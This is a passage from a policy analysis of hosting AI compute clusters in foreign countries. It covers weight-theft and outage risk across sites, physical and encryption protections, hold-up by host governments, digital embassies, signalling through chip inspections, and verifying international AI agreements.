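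Iran gave this reason after the attack, so it is weak evidence of how Iran chose its targets. Iran was also firing at Gulf states because they hosted American forces, so Bahrain and the Emirates would have been in danger even without data centres. Amazon's presence may still have influenced which buildings Iran hit. Either way, local banks and shops suffered because of a dispute over military computing, which may never have taken place in those buildings.

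The strikes also showed a drawback of laws that keep data in the country. Amazon urged its customers to move to the United States, Europe or Asia, as far as their data residency requirements allowed. A customer whose only copies had to stay in Bahrain could not legally move them. A host can avoid this problem by letting customers keep encrypted backups abroad and hold the keys themselves, or through an arrangement like Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg.

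### What happens when an operator spreads its compute

The AI Diffusion Rule's caps would have pushed large operators to spread their chips over several host countries. Suppose the company from A splits its cluster into four equal sites in four countries. Each site holds the same model weights and has a 5 percent chance each year of a breach in which a thief copies them.

The company's model stays secret only if it isn't stolen from any site. If each site has an independent probability *p* of theft, the chance of at least one theft among *n* sites is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 5 percent, the chance is 5 percent with one site and 1 − 0.95^4, or about 18.5 percent, with four.

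Outages, as in the example of American and Chinese operators withdrawing from H, work differently. If each of *n* sites also has an independent 5 percent chance of stopping completely, the average loss is 5 percent of capacity however many sites there are, but the chance of losing everything is 0.05^*n*, which falls very quickly as *n* grows.

| Equal sites | Chance of theft | Average share of capacity lost | Chance of losing all capacity |
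|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 5% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 5% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 40% | 5% | Almost zero |

The 5 percent is invented, and no reliable public figure exists for how often thieves steal model weights. The total risk of theft grows almost in proportion to the number of sites whenever the probability at each site is small. Four sites would suit a company that mainly needs to keep a service running for hospitals, but a single site would be safer for a company with a secret model that a rival state badly wants.

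Splitting a cluster also makes it worse at training. According to Clubic's *Guerre en Iran*, longer distances between chips slow training and reduce the amount of useful computing the same money buys. Google has trained models across several data centres, but four sites of 25,000 chips would not fully replace one of 100,000. Serving users is easier to divide because each site can answer requests on its own.

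### When the sites share a weakness

The table assumes that sites fail independently, but the Iranian strikes show that they don't always. If each of Amazon's three Emirati zones had an independent 5 percent chance of failing in a year, two or more would fail in only about 0.7 percent of years, and almost never on consecutive days. The same war caused two of them to fail within a day of each other, along with a site in another country.

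Even a small shared risk greatly raises the chance of losing every site. Suppose that 1 percentage point of each site's 5 percent risk came from a war that would stop all four sites together. The chance of losing all four would then be about 1 percent, some 1,600 times the figure in the table. A per-country cap does not prevent this, since an operator could comply by building in the Emirates, Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait, all within range of Iran's missiles. A regional cap would protect better against war but would do nothing to reduce theft.

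Thefts at different sites can also have a common cause, such as an administrator's password that works at every site. In the extreme case, where thieves can get into either all the sites or none, the chance of theft stays at 5 percent whether there are four sites or one. A company should not share a password across sites to achieve this, because such a password is more attractive to steal and probably makes each site less secure.

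The calculation also assumes that every site is equally well guarded. If the company split one security budget among four sites and the risk at each rose to 8 percent, the chance of a theft from at least one would be about 28 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, it would have to cut the risk at each site to about 1.3 percent, roughly a quarter of the risk at the original large site.

### Keeping the weights at home

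Sites that never hold the weights do not add to the risk of their theft. If the company kept its model only at a site in A with the same 5 percent risk, the chance of theft would stay at 5 percent however many clusters it ran abroad. Those clusters could still run less valuable models or do work for other customers, but not run the protected model.

A common compromise is to train models at home and serve users from clusters abroad. This protects unfinished models, training data and research, but it does not protect a finished model once the company starts serving it from the host country, because the cluster there needs all the weights. Brookings adds that companies also use inference for research, so a site that never trains a model can still hold valuable secrets.

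The company could instead serve H's users from A, with a short delay. This would keep the weights safest, but H would lose the cluster and whatever control hosting it provided.

Backups are less of a problem because nobody has to read them until they are needed. The company could run the model at two of its four sites and store encrypted copies at the other two, with the keys in A. The chance of theft would be 9.75 percent instead of 18.5. The backup sites could take over if the first two failed, but they would need spare chips, and somebody in A would have to release the keys quickly.

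### What a cap would do for the host

A cap on foreign presence most directly reduces the risk that an order from abroad will shut down compute in H. H could set its own cap and let foreign companies run no more than, for example, 60 percent of the country's compute. An order from abroad to those companies could then switch off at most 60 percent, provided the local operators did not depend on the same foreign software.

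A cap would do much less to prevent spying. A foreign operator that holds the health ministry's records can read them whether it runs 60 percent or 5 percent of the country's compute. H would gain more by deciding which data may go to foreign operators. A cap also would not stop hidden use, because storing phone recordings or running one military model takes only a small part of a large cluster.

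A cap might not make H a less likely target either. Amazon's damaged sites were part of its general cloud service, and Iran's stated objection was to military customers, not to the amount of computing power. A ban on foreign military work would address that objection more directly, but H would have to enforce it on customers it can barely monitor, and an enemy would have to believe the ban had worked.

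### Protecting the weights

Encryption can protect a model even while it runs. Recent Nvidia chips can keep the weights encrypted outside the processor's protected area, and the model's owner can check which software is running before releasing the keys. This makes it much harder for the operator's staff or another customer to copy the weights.

Confidential computing works less well against someone who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors, and showed that an attacker could use the keys to fake the security check on Nvidia's chips. Intel and AMD say their protections are not meant to stop such physical attacks. In H, the property company's electricians have the physical access required for such an attack.

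Encryption helps protect B's developer from spies, but it also makes hidden use harder for H to discover. If the company cannot see what the developer is running, H's inspectors cannot learn it from the company.

A cheaper defence is to limit how fast data can leave the site. A thief with a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could copy a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds. At 10 megabits per second, the same theft would take more than nine days, which gives the company time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic from the systems that hold its model weights. A site that serves users cannot block outgoing traffic completely, because it has to send them answers. Limiting traffic also does not stop a thief from physically removing a drive.

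Vetting and access rules help protect model weights from theft by people with access to the site. The company can screen its employees, require two people to approve any copying of weights, and keep the property company's staff out of the server rooms unless someone escorts them. Escorting still depends on the escort understanding what the visitor is doing, and Microsoft's arrangement for the US Defense Department was weak on this point.

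RAND, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. A developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 3 can stop criminal gangs and some insiders. A developer at level 5 could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, which RAND thought no developer could yet do. The scale is useful for comparing sites, but a level that a company reaches at home may not hold abroad, because H's government could get its agents into the building with a warrant, through jobs at the property company, or by asking the landlord.

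### Protecting the building

The Emirates are considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling for their planned AI campus, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. Officials may also put the most sensitive data underground or inside mountains. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named the first cluster on the campus, Stargate UAE, as a potential target and showed on a map where it was being built. The Straits Times reports that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

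Brookings doubts that such measures would reliably stop a long campaign with swarms of cheap drones, or protect the power supply outside the walls. An underground hall still needs electricity from the surface and somewhere to release its heat, so an attacker could stop the cluster without reaching the chips. The chips would probably survive, though, and the company could restart the cluster after repairing the power and cooling.

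Stronger buildings may cost less than they appear to, because most of a site's capital cost is computing equipment. Doubling the cost of the building would add only about a fifth to the total. Delay and insurance could matter more. One estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the price of war insurance in the Gulf at $5 million for $100 million of cover, 19 times the price before the fighting. Many ordinary commercial policies do not cover war damage.

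In the financial model, a short war would put an Emirati data centre about 1.7 percent behind an American one. A longer war that caused a one-year delay would widen the gap to 7.8 percent and drop the Emirates to sixth place. Both results assume that insurance costs no more than 1 percent of the investment each year. If the quoted price was for a year's cover, it was five times that rate, and an operator that insured its whole site would do considerably worse than the model predicts.

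The Emirates may already be finding it harder to attract tenants. Tom's Hardware cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the campus, had still not signed a lease by September 2026. The strikes are a possible reason, though the talks had already lasted nearly a year before the first drone hit.

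## Whether operators can trust a host's promises

A government that wants a cluster usually promises the operator something, such as cheap electricity or a low tax rate for twenty years. Before building, the operator has to decide whether to believe the promise. Once the chips are on the host's territory, the government has less reason to be generous. Economists call this danger hold-up, in which one side makes an investment it cannot easily take elsewhere and the other side then demands better terms than it agreed to.

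### How the bargain shifts after construction

The American economist Raymond Vernon described the problem in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). While a mining company is still choosing where to dig, several governments may compete for it, so it can ask for low taxes. Once the mine is dug, the company cannot move it, and the government can raise the taxes. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original terms go out of date. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) write in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* that the first bargain favours the company, but power shifts to the host as the company's assets turn into hostages. In a separate article on the book, Eden notes that Vernon developed the idea for natural resources. Chile nationalised its largest American-owned copper mines in the year the book came out.

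A host can also take money from an operator without seizing anything. At $70 per megawatt-hour, a 100-megawatt data centre pays about $5 million a month for electricity. If the host tripled the price, the operator would pay another $10 million, roughly 5 percent of what such a site can earn in a month. Moving would mean losing that income for two years or more, so the operator would probably pay. Not every new cost is hold-up, though. When Finland suspended Google's building work, it was enforcing an environmental law that already existed when Google chose the sites.

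In Vernon's account, a company gives the host a hostage by building there. A host can also give a hostage deliberately, to make its own promise believable. Williamson (1983) observes in *Credible Commitments* that commitments and threats both appear mainly where investments are irreversible and specialised. Commitments are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, while a threat is one side's attempt to gain an advantage first. The Emirates' investments in American data centres could serve as a hostage, since Washington could freeze them if the Emirates seized an American cluster. The best hostage is worth a lot to the giver and little to the holder. Investments this large don't meet that standard, because an American president might be tempted to freeze them in an unrelated dispute.

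A government can also try to bind itself. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, write that rulers can make a promise credible either by building a record of keeping promises or by accepting rules that prevent them from breaking it. They think the first has rarely worked, because a ruler short of money eventually breaks promises. England's early Stuart kings raised most of their loans under threat and repaid them unpredictably. In 1604–05 the Crown borrowed £111,891, nominally for a year, and still owed £20,363 of it in December 1609. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its agreements, and Parliament represented the people who lent the money. Government borrowing grew more than tenfold in nine years.

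Historians dispute how much the new rules achieved. Sussman and Yafeh, in a reply also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, show that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high for decades after 1688 and at times even rose. Both findings can be true, since investors may have lent more while still charging higher interest for the risk. For an operator, this suggests that a new law limiting the powers of H's ministers may help to attract investment long before it makes that investment cheap to insure.

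### When keeping a promise pays

Suppose H would gain S once by breaking its promise, and would then lose a yearly benefit F in taxes, jobs and access to computing power. H gives next year's benefit a weight of δ, a number between 0 and 1, compared with the same benefit today. The lost benefits are worth δF for the first year, δ²F for the second and so on, which adds up to δF/(1 − δ). H keeps its word if:

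S ≤ δF/(1 − δ)

If S is $4 billion, F is $0.5 billion and δ is 0.9, H would lose $4.5 billion to gain $4 billion, so the promise holds, but only narrowly. It fails once δ drops below about 0.89, and at 0.8 H would lose only $2 billion. North and Weingast similarly argue that a king at war who may not survive cares much less about future loans, so a good reputation protects lenders least in a crisis. A government facing bankruptcy or a lost election may reason the same way.

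The formula also assumes that the benefits would continue forever. If both sides knew that the operator would leave after twenty years, H's loss would be $3.95 billion, slightly too little to make its promise credible.

Operators' own governments can also weaken a host's promise. Suppose H believes there is a 10 percent chance each year that country A will force its companies to come home, perhaps through a tax like the one America has threatened on overseas sites. H would then give future benefits less weight, because it would expect to lose some of them anyway. The effective weight falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and the loss falls to about $2.1 billion. A policy meant to keep American companies out of foreign hands could therefore make their existing sites abroad less safe.

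### What a cap does to the promise

| Case | One-off gain, S | Yearly benefit, F | Future loss | Does the promise hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $4 billion | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion | Yes |
| Cap halves F only | $4 billion | $0.25 billion | $2.25 billion | No |
| Cap halves both | $2 billion | $0.25 billion | $2.25 billion | Yes |

The timing of a cap largely determines which case applies. Suppose H lets the company from A build the first half of a large campus and then forbids it to build the rest. The finished half still contains $4 billion of equipment, but H will never get the taxes and jobs it expected from the second half, so it has less reason to treat the company well. If H had announced the cap before construction, the company could have built a smaller site with less to lose, and the balance would have stayed the same.

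An operator's plans to expand therefore give both sides leverage. The host can pressure the operator by delaying the permit for its next data hall, as Malaysia could with its many unbuilt projects. The operator can threaten to build the hall elsewhere if the host changes the terms. A cap on further growth removes both threats, but it leaves the operator more exposed because the operator can't move the cluster it already has.

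A cap weakens a host's promise less if the first chips the host receives are the most useful to it. If half the compute gave H $0.3 billion a year instead of $0.25 billion, H would lose $2.7 billion by breaking its promise. A small cluster would then be safer than a large one, as long as the gain from breaking the promise fell by half. The promise would still not be credible if the cap took effect after the company had installed all $4 billion of equipment.

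### Several operators in one host

A host that cheats one of several foreign operators risks its reputation with the rest, but this may protect them only if they would all respond by staying away. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, examined a similar situation in medieval Europe, where foreign merchants needed protection from the rulers of the cities where they traded. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* gives a later version of the argument, in which a city earns a toll τ on each unit of trade and spends c to protect it. The city stays honest if c ≤ (τ − c) × δ/(1 − δ), which is the condition above with c in place of S and the net toll, τ − c, in place of F. This condition applies only if all the merchants stay away after the city cheats any of them.

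Unless merchants respond jointly, the city can cheat them one at a time, because the last merchant to arrive adds very little to its income. A host country can do the same to cluster operators. Suppose H has four equal operators and could gain $1 billion by cheating any one of them. The first operator benefits H most, and each later one adds less.

| Operators in H | Total yearly benefit | Added by the last operator | What H loses if one leaves |
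|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.20 billion | $0.20 billion | $1.80 billion |
| 2 | $0.35 billion | $0.15 billion | $1.35 billion |
| 3 | $0.45 billion | $0.10 billion | $0.90 billion |
| 4 | $0.50 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.45 billion |

If only the cheated operator leaves each time, H profits from cheating one operator and then a second. It would stop there, because keeping either of the remaining two is now worth more to H than the $1 billion it could take from that operator. Those two have little reason to protest, since their position has improved and they may get their former rivals' grid connections.

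If all four operators would react to the first breach, H would risk $4.5 billion to gain $1 billion. The other three could not simply leave, but they could stop replacing their chips. Even if H kept the full benefit for three more years, the loss would be about $3.3 billion. H's only other option would be to cheat all four at once. It would then gain $4 billion and lose $4.5 billion, the same as with a single large operator.

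Merchants sometimes managed a collective boycott. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily doubled the tariff on a group of Jewish traders from 5 to 10 percent. They sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he withdrew the increase. In 1358 the Hansa, a league of German trading towns, stopped trading with Bruges and threatened to permanently expel any member that broke the embargo. Bruges offered special privileges to individual towns. Kampen, which was outside the league, accepted, but Cologne, a member, refused. Bruges settled in 1360.

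Harbord and von der Fehr (2011), in *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, dispute the need for such punishment. They argue that guilds needed the power to restrict membership, but not to enforce boycotts among their members. In the table, if H admitted only two operators, it would lose more than it gained by cheating either one, even if the other did nothing. Admitting only two would cost H $0.15 billion a year in benefits, but it would make H's promise believable. A cap on the number of operators can therefore strengthen a promise, unlike a cap on growth, which weakens it.

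Cloud companies have nothing like the Hansa. They compete for the same customers, and competition law may stop them from agreeing on a boycott. American and Chinese operators are even less likely to act together, because each side's home state might welcome the other's expulsion. The supplier state is the most plausible enforcer. If H seized an American company's cluster, Washington could refuse chip licences to every operator in the country, whether or not the others wanted to take part. According to the guild study, as states grew larger, they took over the guilds' protective role in a similar way. Operators would then depend on Washington's willingness to act, and some would be denied chips over a dispute that didn't involve them.

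### How clusters differ from mines and pipelines

AI chips lose their value quickly, unlike copper ore in the ground. If the $4 billion of equipment in H lost its value evenly over five years, H could gain only $2.4 billion by seizing it after two years and $1.6 billion after three. By then, even the promise that failed under the cap on growth would hold. The risk of seizure rises again when the operator installs new chips. However, an operator that no longer trusts H can decline to install them, much as a merchant can decide each season whether to come back. A mining company can't do this with its ore.

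A seized cluster may also be hard to use, because the operator could lock the control plane from abroad and the manufacturer could withhold repairs and updates. If H could recover only a quarter of the equipment's value, S would fall to $1 billion, and the promise would hold by a wide margin.

These protections are weaker if H intends to sell the chips rather than run them. Brookings notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, while the wafer-sized chips made by Cerebras, another American company, are much harder to steal. A buyer who reinstalls the software does not need the old operator's passwords. In October 2026, restricted racks were selling in China for several times their normal price, so H could even sell stolen chips for more than they originally cost.

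A locked control plane also doesn't protect the operator from higher taxes or electricity prices. H would want the operator to keep running the cluster, because H hopes to take some of the money it earns. For that kind of hold-up, S depends on how much the operator would pay to avoid moving, not on what H could do with the machines.

### Treaties and contracts

In a bilateral investment treaty, two countries promise to treat each other's investors fairly and to compensate them for seized property. An investor can usually take the host to an international tribunal instead of the host's courts. *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* argues that such a treaty can overcome hold-up by restricting the host's ability to change the terms, but questions whether hosts benefit. If a few poor countries sign to attract investors, the others may have to follow, and all can end up worse off than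 if none had signed.

India's dispute with Cairn Energy, a British oil company, shows that these treaties can help a company recover its money, but their main weakness is that this can take years. In 2012 India extended a tax on company sales to deals made years earlier, and in 2014 its tax office froze Cairn's remaining shares in an Indian business. In December 2020 a tribunal ordered India to pay $1.2 billion. The next July, a French court let Cairn freeze Indian state property in Paris, and within weeks India repealed the retrospective tax. Cairn got its refund in 2022, eight years after the tax office froze its shares, which is long enough that an operator would have replaced its chips at least once.

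Delay also weakens the deterrent. Suppose the company from A has a 60 percent chance of winning back the full $4 billion. If H had to pay at once, its expected gain from seizure would be $1.6 billion. If it paid eight years later, with no interest, the gain would be about $3 billion. Tribunals often add interest, which makes up some of the difference.

A host may also have no treaty with the investor's home country, or may end the one it has. As of 2025 the United States had no bilateral investment treaty with Malaysia, Saudi Arabia or the Emirates, although a company can sometimes get protection by investing through a subsidiary in a third country. India began ending most of its treaties in 2016. Even a company that wins a claim gets money rather than the cluster. The developer from B might not count as an investor, because it only rents chips.

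A stabilisation clause writes the promise into the contract between the company and the government. Some clauses exempt the project from later laws, while others oblige the government to compensate the company for what those laws cost it. In H the company's landlord leases the plot from a provincial authority, which probably can't bind the national parliament. A clause limited to taxes wouldn't cover the electricity price. An exemption from all new laws would be risky for H, because few countries have finished writing their rules on AI, and a clause signed now could exempt the cluster from safety laws passed ten years later.

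A&O Shearman reports that data centre contracts increasingly specify how operators and tenants will divide the cost of regulatory change and approve the budget for it. These terms prevent a further dispute between operator and tenant, but the government is not a party to them and can still change the law. A contract with H also cannot protect the operator from the supplier state, whose November 2026 chip rule does not exempt existing contracts.

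*An Integrated Approach To International Energy Investment Protection*, a guide for energy companies by James and Mauel, recommends relying less on legal remedies to recover losses and more on protections that work before a dispute. One such protection is to increase what the host gains by respecting the bargain.

### Why a tax holiday can weaken a promise

A long tax holiday makes H's promises less credible. Suppose $0.3 billion of H's $0.5 billion yearly benefit is tax, and H exempts the cluster for twenty years, leaving it only $0.2 billion a year until the exemption ends. H's loss from driving the company away would fall from $4.5 billion to about $2.1 billion, well below the $4 billion it could seize. The guild study found a similar result for medieval cities, which had more reason to be honest when tolls were high because they had more to lose from a boycott.

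The tax holiday is also an obvious promise for a government short of money to break, because it exempts profitable foreign companies that cannot leave quickly. India's exemption for foreign cloud companies runs until 2047, so it would have to last through at least four general elections. India still collects some tax each year, because the local resellers that serve Indian customers remain taxable.

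A moderate tax from the first year would give H a steadier interest in the cluster. The company would pay more than under a zero rate that H honoured, but it might still prefer the moderate tax to a zero rate that it expected to last only five years. A government competing with its neighbours for a site may find a moderate tax hard to offer, since a zero rate is easier to advertise.

### Digital embassies

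A digital embassy is a data centre, or part of one, where the host lets another country's law apply. Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such treaty in 2017, and Estonia keeps copies of important state records in Luxembourg so that its government could keep working after an invasion or a major cyberattack. Luxembourg has little to gain from breaking into the site. The records are backups of files that Estonia already holds, and a breach would discourage other countries from storing data there. The arrangement's success so far is therefore weak evidence that a host would keep its promises when breaking them could give it control of a $4 billion cluster.

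Saudi Arabia has proposed a version for commercial AI. In April 2025 its telecoms and technology regulator, CST (2025), published for consultation a draft Global AI Hub Law, which invites foreign governments and large AI and cloud companies to host data in the kingdom. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* notes that, despite its title, the draft covers "advanced technologies" in general. The table follows two law firms' accounts, Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* and CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty*.

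| Type of hub | Who would use it | Which law applies | What it requires | Immunities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government | The guest country's | Agreement between the two states | For staff, premises and technology |
| Extended | A foreign operator | The guest country's | Agreement between the two states | Unclear in the draft |
| Virtual | Customers of an approved provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia | For customers' content, that of their own country | Saudi approval of the provider | None |

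If H had this law, the company from A could run its cluster as an extended hub, but only if A's government signed an agreement and guaranteed that the company would follow the rules. Under a virtual hub, B's courts would have exclusive jurisdiction over the models and data that B's developer stored there. That would address the developer's fear of H's courts, but it would not protect the company's chips or its electricity price, because that jurisdiction covers only customers' content.

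The draft also has wide exceptions. Pinsent Masons report that the Council of Ministers could end any arrangement to protect the kingdom's safety, national security or sovereignty, or if diplomatic relations ceased. In a virtual hub, the authorities could also act if they reasonably considered that the content might harm the kingdom or another state. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* says that officials could enter a hub in an emergency, including a cybersecurity threat. A government could describe almost any suspicious activity on a cluster as such a threat, and an actual embassy has no similar exception for hacking.

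The protections would last at least 120 days after termination so that customers could move their data, according to Pinsent Masons. For private and extended hubs, the agreement between the two states would set the period, according to Mondaq's *Saudi Arabia unveils draft AI law*. A customer could copy even a very large model abroad within 120 days, but an operator would need years to build a replacement site. Country A could negotiate a longer period for an extended hub, and three years would be much closer to what an operator needs.

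No government is likely to give up the right to act against a threat on its own territory, so some exception is unavoidable. North and Weingast's second kind of commitment would require someone other than the ministers, such as an arbitrator, to decide whether the threat was real. Without that, a company has to rely on Saudi Arabia's wish to attract future investors. The law was still under review in June 2026, according to Across Africa News (2026).

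Saudi Arabia may also have proposed the law to help it get American chips that export controls had blocked. In May 2025 Computer Weekly reported that analysts expected embassy status to have this effect. Nvidia then announced a sale of 18,000 advanced chips to a Saudi state-owned company before the law had passed, so the kingdom did not need the law for that. If chips were a large part of the law's appeal, the government now has less reason to pass it.

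### Agreements between governments

A direct agreement between A and H can cover the building and the chips as well as the data, and it gives H more to lose from a breach. If H cheated the company, it could lose defence cooperation or future chip supplies along with the taxes. If the whole agreement were worth $1 billion a year to H, losing it would mean a loss of $9 billion. H would then still have enough reason to keep its promise even if a cap on growth removed $0.25 billion of the benefit from the cluster itself.

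The agreement also ties the cluster to other disputes between the two governments. H might threaten the cluster to win a concession on trade or a military base, and that concession could be worth far more to H than $4 billion. Some dangers are outside H's control, so no host can promise that a site will be physically safe.

H could instead post a deposit as a hostage of the kind Williamson described. In the case where a cap halves F but not S, H gains $4 billion and loses $2.25 billion by breaking its promise. A deposit of a little over $1.75 billion in a neutral country's bank, forfeited if an arbitrator found against H, would make the breach unprofitable. A rich host could easily afford this, but a poor one would have to borrow the money or take it from its schools and hospitals. If the forfeited deposit went to the company, the company might try to provoke a breach, so H would do better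 to have the money go to a third party.

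## Restrictions on operators as signals to other states

Foreign governments also have to judge a host's intentions. The United States, for example, must decide whether the chips it licenses for Malaysia will stay there. A host that wants those chips may restrict its foreign operators partly to reassure the United States. The restriction is good evidence of the host's intentions only if a host that planned to let the chips leave would have refused to adopt it.

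### When a restriction is informative

In 1973 the American economist Michael Spence argued that a degree can tell employers about a worker's ability even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that less able people find the degree harder to get. The same logic applies to hosts. Suppose an outsider's trust is worth *b* to country H, because trusted countries get chip licences more easily. H may be honest, or it may mean to divert compute by smuggling chips out or letting a banned customer use them. If a restriction costs an honest host *h* and a diverting host *d*, it tells the two apart when:

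h < b < d

Only the honest host adopts the restriction if its cost is below *b* and the dishonest host's cost is above *b*. If both costs are below *b*, both kinds of host adopt it and the outsider learns nothing. If both are above *b*, neither adopts it, so a refusal doesn't show that a host is dishonest.

An expensive act can therefore be uninformative, because a diverting host would spend $400 million to gain trust worth $500 million. To be informative, the act must cost a diverting host more than an honest one, and most of that difference comes from the risk of exposure. Let *k* be what the restriction costs any host to carry out, *q* the chance that it exposes diversion, and *L* what exposure would cost. The cost to an honest host is then *h* = *k*, and the expected cost to a diverting host is *d* = *k* + *qL*. If the trust gained, *b*, is worth $500 million, *k* is $20 million and *L*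 is $1 billion, the restriction is informative only if *q* is above 48 percent.

A host that plans to divert chips may also gain more from being trusted than one that plans to run them, since it can resell licensed chips in China at several times their normal price. If so, for the restriction to be a credible signal, a diverting host must lose more from it than it would gain from that trust.

### Statements, disclosure, inspection and expulsion

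The table applies the test to four things H could do, keeping *b* at $500 million and *L* at $1 billion. All the figures are invented except the 95 percent, which is the chance that a random check of 300 serial numbers would detect the theft of 1 percent of the chips.

| Act | Cost to any host | Chance of exposing diversion | Cost to a diverting host | Informative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Almost nothing | 1% | $10 million | No |
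| Disclosure law without checks | $10 million | 10% | $110 million | No |
| Inspection of 300 chips | $20 million | 95% | $970 million | Yes |
| Expulsion of one operator | $300 million | 10% | $400 million | No |

A minister can promise that no chips will leave the country whether or not it is true. The promise is slightly more credible if it is specific enough to disprove, because the government then risks embarrassment.

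If a disclosure law doesn't require anyone to verify what operators report, it gives other states little more than the operators' own figures. Those states also need access to the register of disclosures. If H keeps the register confidential, the US government still has to rely on H's assurances.

Inspection is the most effective option in the table, but only against a large theft. If a single rack of 72 chips were missing from the 100,000 in H, the same check would detect the loss about 19 percent of the time. The cost to a host that diverted the rack would fall to about $214 million, well below the value of trust. Counting chips also would not reveal a banned customer using them remotely.

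Expelling an operator is a weaker signal than the host's heavy losses suggest, because an honest host would bear most of those losses too. A diverting host can move the business to another company. If it were secretly working with China, it might even lose less than an honest host by expelling a Chinese company, because Beijing would have no reason to retaliate for an expulsion it had agreed to.

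### Acts that a host was pressed into

Outside pressure makes a host's consent less informative. If H faces a penalty *P* for refusing a restriction, it will comply whenever the cost is below *b* + *P*. With a penalty of $600 million, *b* + *P* is $1.1 billion, so even a diverting host would accept the inspection that costs it $970 million.

Suppose an outsider thinks H is 80 percent likely to be honest. If 95 percent of honest hosts and 40 percent of diverting ones would volunteer for an inspection, H's offer should raise that estimate to about 90 percent. If pressure would make 99 percent of honest hosts and 95 percent of diverting ones agree to one, H's consent should raise it to only 81 percent.

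A forced inspection can still be useful. It reveals little about H's motives, but inspectors can count the chips as well as they could in a voluntary inspection, and a government that expects inspections may stop diverting chips. The supplier state may care more about stopping diversion than about H's motives. Motives matter more when nobody can check whether diversion has stopped, or when the pressure on H may not last.

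### Malaysia's disclosure plan

Malaysia's trade minister announced the plan to make data centres disclose their chip imports four days before the American rule on remote access, so the plan was not simply a response to it. But Malaysia was already under pressure from the American investigation of Megaspeed and press reports about it. BIS has since said that cooperation will count in licence reviews and that tolerating evasion may bring penalties.

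For now, the plan is closer to a public statement than to a law, and it may not include serial numbers or inspections. A Malaysian government that was secretly helping smugglers could easily have announced the same plan, so it does little to show good faith. The minister later decided to cover only chips under American export controls, which suggests that he designed the plan largely for Washington, though that is not evidence of bad faith.

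The advice to stop serving seven blacklisted companies is also weak evidence, because the United States had already listed them and landlords had begun to drop Megaspeed anyway.

An outsider can learn more from two other acts. According to Megaspeed, BIS officers joined Malaysian officials in inspecting its sites, and a government with something to hide would have had reason to keep the American officers away. Malaysia has also asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers, which would give the ministry a list to compare with the operators' declarations. Neither act is conclusive, because nobody has said what the inspectors checked, and Washington could probably get Nvidia's list without Malaysia's help.

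The signalling test also does not account for competence. Even a sincere government with Malaysia's limited records and customs checks could have lost the same chips. To reassure the United States, Malaysia has to show that it is both willing and able to find diverted chips, and a checked register would help it show both.

### The Emirates' exclusivity

The United Arab Emirates gave up more. G42 sold its Chinese investments and dropped its Chinese partners, and the government later promised to cut AI ties with China. These sacrifices were smaller than they might seem, because G42 presumably received a fair price for its shares and Huawei had few AI chips to export in 2025. Neither the sale nor the promise would have stopped a determined government from secretly passing American technology to China.

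The arrangements for running the chips are better evidence. American companies are due to operate the data centres on the Abu Dhabi campus and, under the reported agreement, would receive about four-fifths of the imported chips. A host that planned to divert those chips would have to get them past the American company's staff, whereas a host with no such plan loses only some independence. The Emirates' existing investments in the United States also help, because the American government could seize or freeze them if the Emirates broke their commitments. It could not do this with money that the Emirates have only promised to invest.

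A government that stands to gain more chips must give stronger evidence of its good faith. The reported agreement covers so many chips that a government planning to misuse even a small fraction of them would make considerable concessions to get them. Selling some shares might be enough to show good faith for a small order, but it isn't enough for one this large.

The Emirates also broke with Chinese partners under pressure from American officials and Microsoft. To an outsider, the break is therefore evidence that the Emirates valued American chips more than Chinese partners, but it doesn't show that they would protect the chips if nobody were watching. Alibaba's new data centre in Dubai fits that reading, though the Emirates' promise may never have covered it.

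### What proposed AI agreements ask of hosts

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would need similar evidence about one another. Researchers have proposed several ways to provide it, all of which depend on the countries that host large clusters. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, such as satellite images, customs records and chips that report their own location. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the consent of the state under suspicion, so a host can block some of the most direct checks by refusing.

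*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly from RAND researchers, considers rules on activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. Companies would declare which large clusters they own and what they do with them. Outsiders would test these declarations using secure hardware that lets them examine a model without copying it. They would also look for undeclared work on known clusters and for undeclared clusters.

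The paper concludes that every state hosting large-scale compute would have to commit to the rules, because a state outside the agreement could break them itself or rent its machines to a member that wanted to. It suggests using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative states. It also suggests early reporting by host governments and cloud companies, which may notice a violation on their territory or machines before international inspectors do. Reporting a violation would direct suspicion at the company or government reported, while staying silent could make the host government or cloud company look involved.

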